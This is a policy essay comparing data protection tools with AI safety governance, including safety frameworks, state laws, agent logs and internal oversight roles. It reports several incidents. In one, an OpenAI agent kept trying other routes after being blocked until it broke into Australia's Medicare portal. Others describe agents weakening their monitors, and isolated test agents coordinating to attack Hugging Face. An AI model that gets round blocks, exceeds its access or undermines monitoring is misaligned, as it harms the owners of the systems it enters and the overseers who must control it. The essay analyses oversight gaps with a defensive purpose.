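3. Before release, it carries out a full assessment, which must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. It has to leave a safety margin in case the model improves afterwards or the tests failed to bring out its full ability.
4. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold it back.
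5. It sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must include the foreseeable conditions under which its case for safety would no longer hold.

The developer must update the report if one of those conditions occurs, or if other developments seriously undermine its reasoning. The code's examples match the ways models gain abilities: further training, additional tools, more computation when the model runs, and use in new products. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the abilities haven't changed. At METR's rate, time horizons roughly triple in six months.

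| | DPIA | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the system, its risks and the safeguards | Required | Required |
| Who writes it | The organisation that wants to go ahead | The organisation that wants to go ahead |
| Tests of the model | Optional | Required, including a search for unexpected abilities |
| Limits set in advance | None | Measurable levels, which the developer chooses |
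| When to reassess | Where necessary, at least when the risk changes | After listed kinds of change, and usually every six months for the most capable models |
| When an outsider sees it | If the organisation rates the remaining risk as high, or if the regulator asks | By the time the model goes on sale, whatever the rating |

The first two rows show that much of the code is in effect a DPIA for models. A developer may even express its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate", which leaves as much room for guesswork as a DPIA does. The lower rows show where the code improves on a DPIA. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went far beyond what companies were doing and could improve safety if enough of them adopted it.

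The hospital could copy the list of conditions with very little effort. Its DPIA could state that the conclusions lapse if the supplier changes the model, lets it send messages or uses it to decide who gets an appointment. Whoever reads the supplier's next update notice would then know whether a review was due, without judging whether "the risk" had changed.

The code's biggest weakness is that the developer sets the levels and decides what is acceptable. The developer also doesn't have to wait for an answer from the AI Office, which normally receives the report by the day of release and sometimes gets the full version up to 15 business days later. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was due to gain its powers to demand information and order recalls in August 2026, so it has had little time to use them.

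### What the American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made safety frameworks compulsory for large frontier developers, companies that train the most capable models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also publish a report on their assessments when they release a new model or substantially modify an old one. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation.

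New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, similarly requires developers above the same revenue threshold to publish a framework. It also requires developers to register with the state. Both laws require them to report serious incidents.

Illinois goes further than either. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, large frontier developers must undergo an independent audit every year, which no other state had required. The audit is the part of the law that least resembles a DPIA, which no one outside the organisation has to review.

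A yearly audit may be too slow for a technology that changes this fast, depending on what the auditors examine. If they test one model's abilities, their findings will soon be out of date. If they check whether the company ran its tests when it promised to, and what it did about bad results, their findings should last longer, because a company's habits change more slowly than its models. The risk is that auditors will only check that the company has the right documents, which is how symbolic compliance took hold in privacy law.

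All three laws let the company set its own thresholds. In California, a developer could publish a framework with thresholds so high that no model would reach them for years, and then follow it. Publication at least lets competitors, journalists and researchers point this out.

### Do developers keep to their frameworks?

Anthropic wrote the first of these frameworks in 2023 and promised to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. In February 2026, it removed its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped and that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. The new policy puts more weight on published plans and regular risk reports.

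The argument about competitors is serious, and a single company can't solve that problem alone. But competitors existed in 2023 too, and a promise to pause is only worth something if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt its business. The argument is a case for putting the rule into law, where it would bind every company at once. California's law would require Anthropic to publish and justify such a change, but it wouldn't stop a company from weakening its framework. The EU code does somewhat better, because its signatories, including Anthropic, still commit to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable.

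A company can also keep its framework but not follow it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A legal duty to follow a framework can therefore be strict or loose, depending on how the company worded it.

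There is little systematic evidence on whether developers follow their safety frameworks. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues used companies' public disclosures to grade 16 of them on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The average score was a little over 50% overall and 17% for protecting models from theft. Some of the companies may have done more than they disclosed, and the commitments were broader than a safety framework. Nobody has yet published a comparable study of whether developers ran the tests in their frameworks on time and acted on the results. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company sometimes acts on a bad result, but outsiders can't count the cases in which a company saw one and released the model anyway.

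### Models that companies use before release

Many of these rules centre on the day a model goes on sale. By then, the developer's staff may have used it for months, perhaps with fewer safeguards than customers will get. They can give it access to the company's code and ask it to help build the next model. If it can find unknown software flaws or get round its restrictions, the staff already relying on it may be the first to find out.

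METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is one of the few outside examinations of internal use. Newsroom America reports that it found AI might be speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it said the evidence could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. This is a useful protection, but the public still has to take METR's word for the conclusions.

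The American pre-release framework offers little here, because 30 days before launch is late in the period of a model's internal use. The EU code covers more, since its rule on acceptable risk applies to developing and using a model as well as selling it. The light tests run throughout development, but the only full assessment the code always requires comes before release. California requires large developers to cover internal use in their frameworks and to send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. That interval is reasonable, because at METR's rate a time horizon grows by a factor of about 1.8 in three months. But the summaries are confidential and depend on what the company chose to assess.

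Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reports from AI companies have not been enough and that governments need to see more of what happens inside these companies. Access during development would probably be more useful than access in the last month, because a developer that finds a problem early can still change how it trains the model.

Data protection law has an unexpected advantage in this area, because the GDPR applies to processing whether or not anyone sells a product. A developer in Dublin that lets an unreleased model read all its employees' messages probably needs to do a DPIA first. It may not need one if the model reads only source code, even if the model has become very good at breaking into computers.

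## Can these tools follow an AI agent that chooses its own steps?

Before an agent starts work, an organisation can decide and record what the agent may access, but it can't record what the agent will do, because the agent chooses its steps as it goes. DPIAs and processing registers rely on descriptions written in advance, so they suit an agent only if something keeps the agent within that description.

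### One business trip, field by field

Suppose the hospital gives its staff an AI agent with access to their email, their calendars and a payment card. A surgeon asks it to arrange a trip to a conference in Lisbon for under €1,500. The agent takes these steps, none of which anyone specified:

1. It searches her email for the invitation and reads a thread in which a colleague explains that chemotherapy will keep him at home.
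2. It finds a cheap flight that clashes with her Thursday clinic, and moves eleven patients to another day.
3. The airline asks for a passport number, so the agent opens a scan that she once sent to the personnel department to prove her right to work.
4. It books a room through a hotel site that nobody at the hospital has heard of, and pays.
5. It saves a note for next time that she needs a step-free room.

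The hospital had to fill in its register before any of this happened.

| Register field | What the hospital could write in advance | What happened on this trip |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Helping staff with administrative tasks | Booking travel, rescheduling patients, remembering the surgeon's needs |
| Categories of people and data | Staff, patients and contacts; anything in emails, files and calendars | A colleague's cancer treatment, eleven appointments, a passport scan, a hint about the surgeon's health |
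| Categories of recipients | Travel companies and other service providers | An airline, a payment company, an unknown hotel site |
| Time limits for erasure | A fixed period for the agent's notes and history | The hospital's limit covers its own copies; the hotel site sets its own |

Everything in the middle column is true, but it would also be true if the agent had emailed the eleven patients about the conference, so a reader can't tell from the entry whether something went wrong. EFSA's entry for Copilot already had this problem in its data field, which could cover anything in a prompt or file. With an agent, the problem also affects the purposes and the recipients. The hospital has arguably still complied with Article 30, which requires only categories of recipients, and time limits only "where possible".

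The hospital could instead write a narrower entry, covering only the sharing of staff names, travel dates and passport numbers with airlines and hotels. That entry would be informative, but the agent would have gone outside it at the first step.

A human secretary might have taken all five steps, and no register ever listed those either. The register could be vague because a person with some judgement filled the gaps. A secretary who reads about the chemotherapy knows to keep quiet about it, and would probably ring the surgeon before moving eleven patients. An agent may have decent judgement too, but the hospital can only find out by testing it, and a flaw would affect all 3,000 staff at once. A stranger's email is also unlikely to make a secretary send the hospital's files to an attacker, but EchoLeak could make Copilot do roughly that.

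### What happens to purpose limitation?

The GDPR requires purposes to be specific, and "helping staff with administrative tasks" is probably not specific enough. In 2013 the Article 29 Working Party gave "improving users' experience" and "marketing purposes" as examples of wording that is usually too vague. Britain's ICO now lists purposes "set too broadly" among the new risks of agents, along with processing more personal information than a task needs.

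The requirement of a specific purpose is also hard to apply when an agent reuses data collected for something else. The personnel department collected the passport scan to check the surgeon's right to work, and the agent used it to book a flight. Article 6(4) allows a new use if it is compatible with the old one. The controller must consider the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for the person, and the safeguards. Booking the surgeon's own flight is clearly compatible, since she asked for it, but the answer would be different if the agent had found a colleague's passport in the same mailbox and booked him a seat as well.

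With ordinary software, someone at the hospital makes this judgement once, when the new use is first considered. With an agent, the question can come up several times while it arranges one trip, with no lawyer present. The hospital can rely on the agent to judge compatibility itself, which would need a lot of testing, or it can prevent most of the questions from arising by limiting what the agent can open. If the agent can open only the invitation, the travel dates and a passport number that the surgeon has typed in for this purpose, it never sees the personnel file. This makes the agent less useful, because it will have to ask her for things it could have looked up.

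### Who is the controller when the agent decides?

The agent can't be the controller, because the GDPR gives that role to people and organisations. The hospital decided to use the agent and what to use it for, so it remains responsible for the steps it didn't foresee. The ICO takes the same view of organisations in general in its January 2026 report, in a passage quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

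The supplier's position is less clear. A processor may handle personal data only on the controller's documented instructions, and it is hard to say whether "arrange my trip" instructs the supplier's software to read about a colleague's chemotherapy. If the supplier starts deciding what the data are for, for example by keeping the surgeon's messages to improve its product, Article 28(10) makes it a controller for that use. The airline and the hotel site are controllers of whatever data they receive. If the airline has its own agent, the two agents could settle which data to exchange, and each organisation might then say the other is responsible.

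The Spanish authority's guidance also leaves this to case-by-case analysis, according to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026). The hospital and its supplier can settle much of it by agreeing in a contract which actions count as instructed and who is responsible for the rest.

When people use agents privately, data protection law leaves a gap that a contract can't close. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so a man who gives an agent access to his mailbox to plan a family holiday has no duties under it. The company that provides the agent does have duties, but the friends who wrote to him don't know that an agent is reading their messages.

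### Is data protection law the wrong tool for agents?

The legal scholar Mark Fenwick, the lawyer Paulius Jurcys and Minssen argue in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* that agents and data protection law are fundamentally mismatched. They say consent and purpose limitation become "functionally obsolete" when nobody can determine in advance what an agent will intend. They also think the line between personal and non-personal data collapses when an agent draws on so much context. For example, a hotel's list of accessible rooms is not personal data, but a note that the surgeon needs a step-free room reveals something about her health.

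The opposing view is that the existing rules are good enough if organisations limit and log what their agents can reach. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, makes the most detailed case for this in its 71-page *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection* summarises the AEPD's message as a rejection of both uncritical adoption and outright refusal, and adds that a well-designed agent can strengthen compliance. The British regulator has been more tentative. The legal blog Inside Privacy points out that the regulator's January report is explicitly not guidance.

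The law firm Pearl Cohen lists the safeguards in the Spanish guidance. Several would have changed the Lisbon trip:

| Safeguard | Effect on the trip |
|---|---|
| Whitelists and catalogues of approved services | The agent books through hotel sites that the hospital has checked |
| Filtering and pseudonymising data | It gets the invitation without the rest of the thread |
| Separate compartments and strict time limits for memory | The note about the room stays with travel bookings and then expires |
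| Control over the degree of autonomy | It can search for flights freely but must ask before it pays or moves a patient |
| "Golden" tests, which compare an agent's results with known good ones | The hospital reruns 50 sample trips after every update |

The guidance also calls on organisations to accept that agents may fail and to give the data protection officer more power. Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026) concludes that adding an agent to a service will often change the processing enough to require a new compliance review. A hospital that adds an agent to its email system therefore can't assume that the system's existing DPIA covers the agent.

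The claim of a fundamental mismatch seems too strong. The legal test concerns the controller's purposes, and the hospital's purpose can stay fixed while the agent's steps vary. But Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen describe agents that pursue open-ended objectives and revise their own goals, and the Spanish safeguards work largely by preventing the hospital's agent from doing this. The remaining disagreement is about whether organisations will accept the restrictions. An agent that needs approval for every payment saves less time, and a competitor will sell one that doesn't need it. Careful drafting also cannot show whether an agent stays within its limits.

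### What the Irish regulator stopped

On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that several global technology companies had dropped plans to train AI models on people's private messages. The companies had intended to extract the messages through agents or similar personalised tools that users connect to their email and messaging accounts. The DPC told them that training on private communications is a serious intrusion and doesn't comply with the GDPR. It was particularly concerned about the other people in those conversations, who are unlikely to know about the agent.

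This is a real change in conduct, and the companies made it unusually early, before the training happened. The DPC reported the result itself and named none of the companies, so outsiders can't check their commitments. The DPC promised to check them and threatened further action if necessary. It has commitments from several companies on special category data, such as health records, and is still negotiating on this.

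The statement is expressly about the use of personal data for training. An agent could comply with all of the statement and still book the wrong flight after reading the colleague's email about chemotherapy. It could also forward the email to the hotel and still comply, though that might break other parts of the GDPR. The DPC plans to keep looking at other data protection issues that agents raise, which could lead it to look more closely at what agents do.

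### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the incident on 24 September (*Press conference*, 2026). OpenAI's research team had asked the agent, an internal model, to look into public spending on medicine. When it was repeatedly blocked, it tried other ways to get the information until it got in. It read public and non-public files and wrote to the server.

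According to emails and text messages later tabled in parliament and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the portal. There, without an account or password, it found a way to make the server run commands sent through the public reporting page. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file.

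The harm was small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, who said the data were aggregated statistics and the impact was "relatively minor". OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The delay was much worse:

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
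| 19 June | The agent enters the portal (18 June in the United States) | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team finds the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw, and Services Australia reports it to the national cyber security centre | 88 |
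| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done, and at least another 29 to tell the agency. *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (Compton, 2026) relays the company's account that it notified officials after discovering the activity, which is accurate but omits the delay between the two. The government then took nine days to pass the news from an inbox to the prime minister's office.

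Albanese complained that OpenAI had sent its notice to a public mailbox. Services Australia had set up that mailbox for security tip-offs from the public, so it was a reasonable place to report a flaw. But the email described the matter as a "security vulnerability", although OpenAI had found out that its own agent had broken into a government server. A company that discovers such a break-in should probably report it by phone.

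OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It evidently had records of what the agent did, but nobody had acted on them in June. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes the security researcher Ax Sharma, who concluded that organisations using agents need dedicated monitoring of what the agents do while they run. Sharma argued that if OpenAI couldn't see its agent attacking someone else's system in real time, other organisations should assume that they can't either.

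### What would a DPIA, a register and an officer have caught?

The GDPR didn't govern this research, but suppose that it had applied to both organisations.

OpenAI would hardly have needed a DPIA to study public spending figures, because it had no plan to process personal data. If it had written one anyway, it would have been useful to ask what the agent does when a website refuses its requests. A project team could test this by running the agent on a copy of a government website that refuses every request. Services Australia might have assessed the portal, but a DPIA would have found a low risk to individuals because the site publishes aggregated statistics. Finding a flaw in a server requires a security test.

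A register entry would not have helped, because the description "Research into public spending on medicine; no personal data" was true both before and during the break-in.

Before the research began, a data protection officer could have asked why an agent without the usual safeguards had access to the open internet. In August, an officer who saw the security team's record could have insisted on telling Australia that week. But an officer's legal tasks concern personal data, and nobody was obliged to bring either matter to an officer. An officer also could not look through billions of runs.

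A list of approved websites might also have failed to stop the attack, because the portal was open to the public and an agent researching medical spending would have had good reason to visit it. The attack went through the same page as ordinary queries, so OpenAI would have needed a control that examined what the agent sent as well as where it sent it.

### Who has to report an agent's misconduct?

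Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The controller has 72 hours to tell the regulator after becoming aware of the breach. If the risk to people is high, the controller must also tell those affected.

If the travel agent sent the chemotherapy email to the hotel, the hospital would probably have a breach. It is less clear whether there would be a breach if the agent moved eleven patients using access that the hospital had deliberately given it. A patient might wait three more weeks for a scan, but no security measure would have failed, so the hospital could argue that it had nothing to report.

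New York and California have created similar duties for AI developers, which cover what they call critical safety incidents.

| | GDPR | New York's RAISE Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Any controller | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | Frontier developers |
| What they report | Breaches of personal data | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
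| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives the report | The data protection authority | The state | The state's emergency services office; for the 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police |

These laws don't depend on personal data, which is an improvement, but their threshold for harm is high. California's definition covers deaths and injuries resulting from stolen model weights or from loss of control over a model. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. The last case it covers is a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

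The Medicare breach probably fits none of these. Nobody was hurt, and the blocks the agent got round belonged to the Australian government. The GDPR wouldn't have required a report either, since no personal data leaked. An agent can therefore break into a government server, read its internal files and write to it without triggering either duty to report. If it had copied one patient's record, the GDPR's reporting deadline would at least have started to run.

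Even where a duty applies, the deadline runs from when the company finds out. A 72-hour rule counted from 12 August would have expired on 15 August, and California's 15-day limit on 27 August. Either deadline would have brought the news forward by at least two weeks, but would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. Counting from discovery also creates a poor incentive, because a company that monitors its agents badly gets a later deadline.

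None of the three laws requires a developer to warn the organisation whose system its agent entered. That organisation is the one that can fix the flaw the agent used, check for damage and find out whether anyone else has used the same flaw. A rule requiring developers to tell the system's owner within 72 hours, whatever kind of data was involved, would be simple to write and fairly easy to comply with.

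Companies can do more than the law requires. On 16 September, six days after the email to Services Australia, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act against its intentions. It released six reports at the same time. A month later, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported another four, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" and had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. The scheme has given the public a good deal of information that no law would have, but OpenAI decides which cases count and when to publish them.

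### Identifiers, logs, permissions and registers of agents

Researchers and companies have proposed several tools made for agents. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues discuss three of them: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Other proposals would restrict an agent's permissions or list agents in a register.

An agent identifier lets the other party see that it is dealing with an agent and whose agent it is. Some are already in use. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests cryptographically, so a website can verify where they come from. If the agent in the Medicare case had done this, Services Australia could have traced the intrusion to OpenAI in June, provided somebody read the server's records. Identifiers don't help with agents whose owners want to hide, and a company might not attach one to an internal research model.

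An action log records what the agent did, step by step. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a chain linking the source data to the agent's decision, then to the action and its effect, with an extra entry whenever one agent hands work to another. For the Lisbon trip, such a log would show that the agent opened the passport scan and moved eleven appointments, along with the name of the hotel site.

A log could also make the register useful. The hospital could state the agent's limits in the register in advance, then add the actual recipients and types of data from the log every month. A reader could compare the two and see where the agent had exceeded its limits.

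The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers must generally keep the logs for at least six months, but a travel-booking agent isn't high-risk. Detailed logs also create a privacy problem because they contain the chemotherapy email that the agent should never have opened, so access to them should be restricted and they need a deletion date. They also have to be out of the agent's reach, since OpenAI has reported cases in which its agents weakened the systems that monitor them. The Medicare case shows that a log can take weeks to become useful if nobody reads it.

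**Permission limits.** Darapaneni and colleagues divide an agent's authority into four parts: the data it may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. The hospital can use software to restrict the data, tools and actions by hiding the personnel files, withholding the tool that reschedules patients and capping the card at €1,500. Inferences are much harder to control. No setting stops a model from concluding that a guest who needs a step-free room may have trouble walking, so the hospital can only withhold the information that would lead to that conclusion.

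Payment companies and technology firms are building such limits into their systems. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, users sign a digital "mandate" that states what the agent may buy. The alternative is for a person to approve each step, but some evidence suggests this becomes less effective as the requests add up. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but a person who says yes that often is probably no longer reading closely. Anthropic had earlier found that confining the agent to certain folders and network addresses cut the number of requests by 84% in its own use. Firm limits on routine matters leave people with fewer requests to review, and so a better chance of noticing an important one, such as the request about the eleven patients.

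**Registers of agents.** An organisation could keep a register of the AI agents that have access to its systems. Microsoft announced a product with this function, Agent 365, in November 2025. A public register would be harder to compile because developers disclose little. The AI Agent Index, published in 2025 by Stephen Casper and colleagues, documented 67 agents using public information and correspondence with developers. Only 19.4% had a published safety policy, and fewer than 10% had a reported outside safety evaluation. A public register could reveal the same kinds of information, but many of its fields would be empty unless a law required developers to fill them.

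The hospital doesn't have to wait for one. Its own entry for the travel agent could list who can switch the agent off, which tools it can use, how much it can spend, when it was last tested and with what result, and where its log is stored. The hospital knows all of this before the surgeon types her request, and an auditor could check each item.

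## Could an independent officer oversee AI behaviour inside a company?

A register entry for an AI agent is useful only if somebody checks that it is accurate and can act when it isn't. Many organisations are already giving this work to the people who handle data protection.

### Privacy staff are already getting the work

In a survey, the IAPP (2025) and Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, asked which parts of an organisation had, or would have, extra responsibility for AI governance. Privacy came first with 57%, just ahead of legal (55%), security (53%) and IT (52%). The IAPP is an association of privacy professionals, and most respondents probably were too, so the narrow lead means little. But the results suggest that many privacy teams have this work or expect it. They have other new tasks too. In the IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (2024), 80% of respondents said their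 privacy function had taken on additional responsibilities of some kind.

These teams seem to have less time than before. ISACA, an association for people who work in IT audit, security and privacy, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals from its own community for its 2026 report, and 65% said their job was more stressful than five years earlier. The most common source of stress was rapid change in technology, which 71% named, up from 63% the year before. ISACA also found that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year, though a fall that large may partly reflect a different mix of respondents.

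For *GDPR at eight* (2026), VinciWorks surveyed 198 compliance and data protection professionals. The company sells compliance training, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but 31% of respondents didn't know when their organisation had last reviewed its main GDPR risk assessments. A team in that position is unlikely to notice that a supplier has replaced the model behind a chatbot.

Data protection officers (DPOs) worry about being made responsible for AI projects. Forvis Mazars' *The evolving role of the DPO in AI governance*, a consultancy's account of a discussion among practitioners, describes DPOs becoming the default contact for AI because it often uses personal data. The participants thought DPOs should support and challenge AI projects but never own them. EFDPO's *AI Officer and DPO*, from a European federation of DPOs, recommends appointing one person to promote AI and another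 to check it, but acknowledges that most organisations can't afford a full-time checker.

A part-time checker may be enough for an organisation that only buys AI. The hospital's DPO, for example, could get colleagues to run the 600 test bookings, take the results to the board and ask for a fix. A company that trains its own models needs much more than a part-time checker.

### What a data protection officer takes for granted

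A data protection officer (DPO) can be effective because the law protects the post, and the officer reports to top management and can contact a regulator. A law could give an officer for AI behaviour the same status with few changes, but job protection doesn't ensure that managers will listen to the officer.

The DPO's working method is harder to transfer to AI oversight. To find out what an organisation does, a DPO mainly reads documents and asks people. This works if somebody in the organisation knows the answer, but perhaps nobody does when an AI agent chooses its own steps.

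OpenAI had this problem in 2026, when its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, reconstructed the events from OpenAI's disclosures and other public sources. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack, in which agents stole credentials and copied private code.

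| Date in 2026 | What happened | What an officer would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents communicate on an improvised message board; a team at OpenAI notices but doesn't understand the significance | Access to the agents' logs, and staff who could interpret them |
| 27 June | Responders link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advise that stopping it is not required | A right to hear about this, and the power to stop a test |
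| 4 to 7 July | Agents crash an internal server; OpenAI patches it and resumes the evaluations | The power to keep the tests paused until somebody found the cause |
| July | Agents attack Hugging Face; OpenAI takes a week to realise that its models are responsible | Monitoring of tests as well as of products |

An officer who interviewed the team in May would have heard that nothing serious was going on, and the team would have believed it. The documents would not have helped much either. An officer could have found plenty of statements about the importance of OpenAI's monitors, which read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors did not run on these evaluations.

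An officer for AI behaviour would therefore need direct access to models, logs and raw test results. People outside a development team have been given this kind of access before. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the model's unedited reasoning and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual restrictions. It would be odd for a company to give its own officer less access than that.

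The officer would also need technical staff and computing power. Someone who spent ten seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files, working eight hours a day, would take about five weeks and finish long after the attack. The officer's team would therefore use AI to search the logs and would have to test whether that AI misses things, which a lawyer with a small privacy team can't do alone.

Finally, the officer would need authority over training, testing and internal use. The power to block a release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened during testing. The officer would have needed the authority to order a pause on 27 June and keep it in place while the engineers complained about the delay.

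### Who can stop a model today?

Several AI companies have roles that meet some of these requirements. The table compares them with a DPO.

| Role | Who appoints | Reports to | Power to stop a release | Protection from dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO under the GDPR | The organisation | Top management | None | Yes, for performing the job's tasks |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified in the policy's governance rules | Decides with the chief executive; both inform the board | Yes, shared with the chief executive | None in those rules |
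| OpenAI's head of safety systems | Company management | A vice-president in charge of research and safety | Can recommend; company leaders decide | No special protection known |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board | The foundation's board | Yes | Members are directors, so managers can't simply dismiss them |
| Executive who monitors risk under the EU code | The company | Up to the company | None from the code itself | No special protection for the post |

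Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives its Responsible Scaling Officer more authority than any DPO has. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, reviews major contracts and oversees whether safety work has enough resources. The officer and the chief executive jointly decide whether a risk report is adequate and what the company may do next, but the policy doesn't set out what happens if they disagree.

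The post is also not very independent. In October 2024 Anthropic gave it to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Under the GDPR, which favours independence over influence, a DPO who helped to run the work they were checking would have a conflict of interest. Anthropic's choice favours influence, because a co-founder who understands the research is hard to ignore or mislead.

If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers' models already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report. The trust is a group of outside trustees meant to keep the company to its public mission. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

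OpenAI divides oversight among more people. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The committee is part of the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. In a 2024 update, OpenAI gave the committee the authority to delay releases. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's own board, but UNB reports that he can observe its meetings and see all its safety information.

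Kolter testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had caused delays many other times. He said it had met no resistance. This is better evidence than an organisation chart, because it shows that the committee affected when OpenAI released its models. The testimony would be more useful if OpenAI published which models the committee delayed, for how long, and what changed in the meantime.

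The committee's main weakness is capacity. Its members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It is also not public whether anyone told the committee about the message board before the attack. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who also advises the US government's AI testing centre. He brings technical expertise, but the committee still needs employees to go through the logs. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge AI developers by externally verifiable behaviour and results, a standard that would suit his own committee too.

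The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to divide responsibility instead of creating one powerful officer. Companies must assign responsibility for overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. A company can meet this requirement by, among other things, giving oversight to a board committee and monitoring to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development. It must also provide enough staff, money and computing power.

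OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns oversight for EU purposes to the board of its Irish subsidiary but doesn't name the executive who monitors risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety systems left and the safety teams moved under a new Vice President of Research and Safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. If the new vice president also monitors risk, the arrangement fits the code badly. OpenAI may have given that task to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer.

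Combining research and safety isn't always harmful. Safety staff can influence training earlier if they work closely with the people doing it, and privacy specialists were most useful when they worked alongside product teams. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the reorganisation. But staff who help build a model shouldn't be the only people who judge it.

### The case for internal audit

In 2023 Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that developers of advanced AI need an internal audit function separate from their safety teams. Banks and other large companies commonly divide risk management into three "lines". The teams that run the business manage their own risks, specialist risk teams support and challenge them, and internal auditors check whether the whole arrangement works. The auditors report to the board, so that senior managers can't control what the board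 hears.

At an AI company, the safety team would test whether a model tries to escape its test environment, and the auditors would check whether the safety team would notice an attempt. The auditors could list every place where agents run and check that each one is monitored, which would probably have exposed the gap at OpenAI. They could also plant a fake message board in a test environment and measure how long it takes anyone to report it.

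Schuett thought internal auditors could find risk controls that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. He acknowledged that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practice. The last problem is serious in a field where experts disagree about what good practice is.

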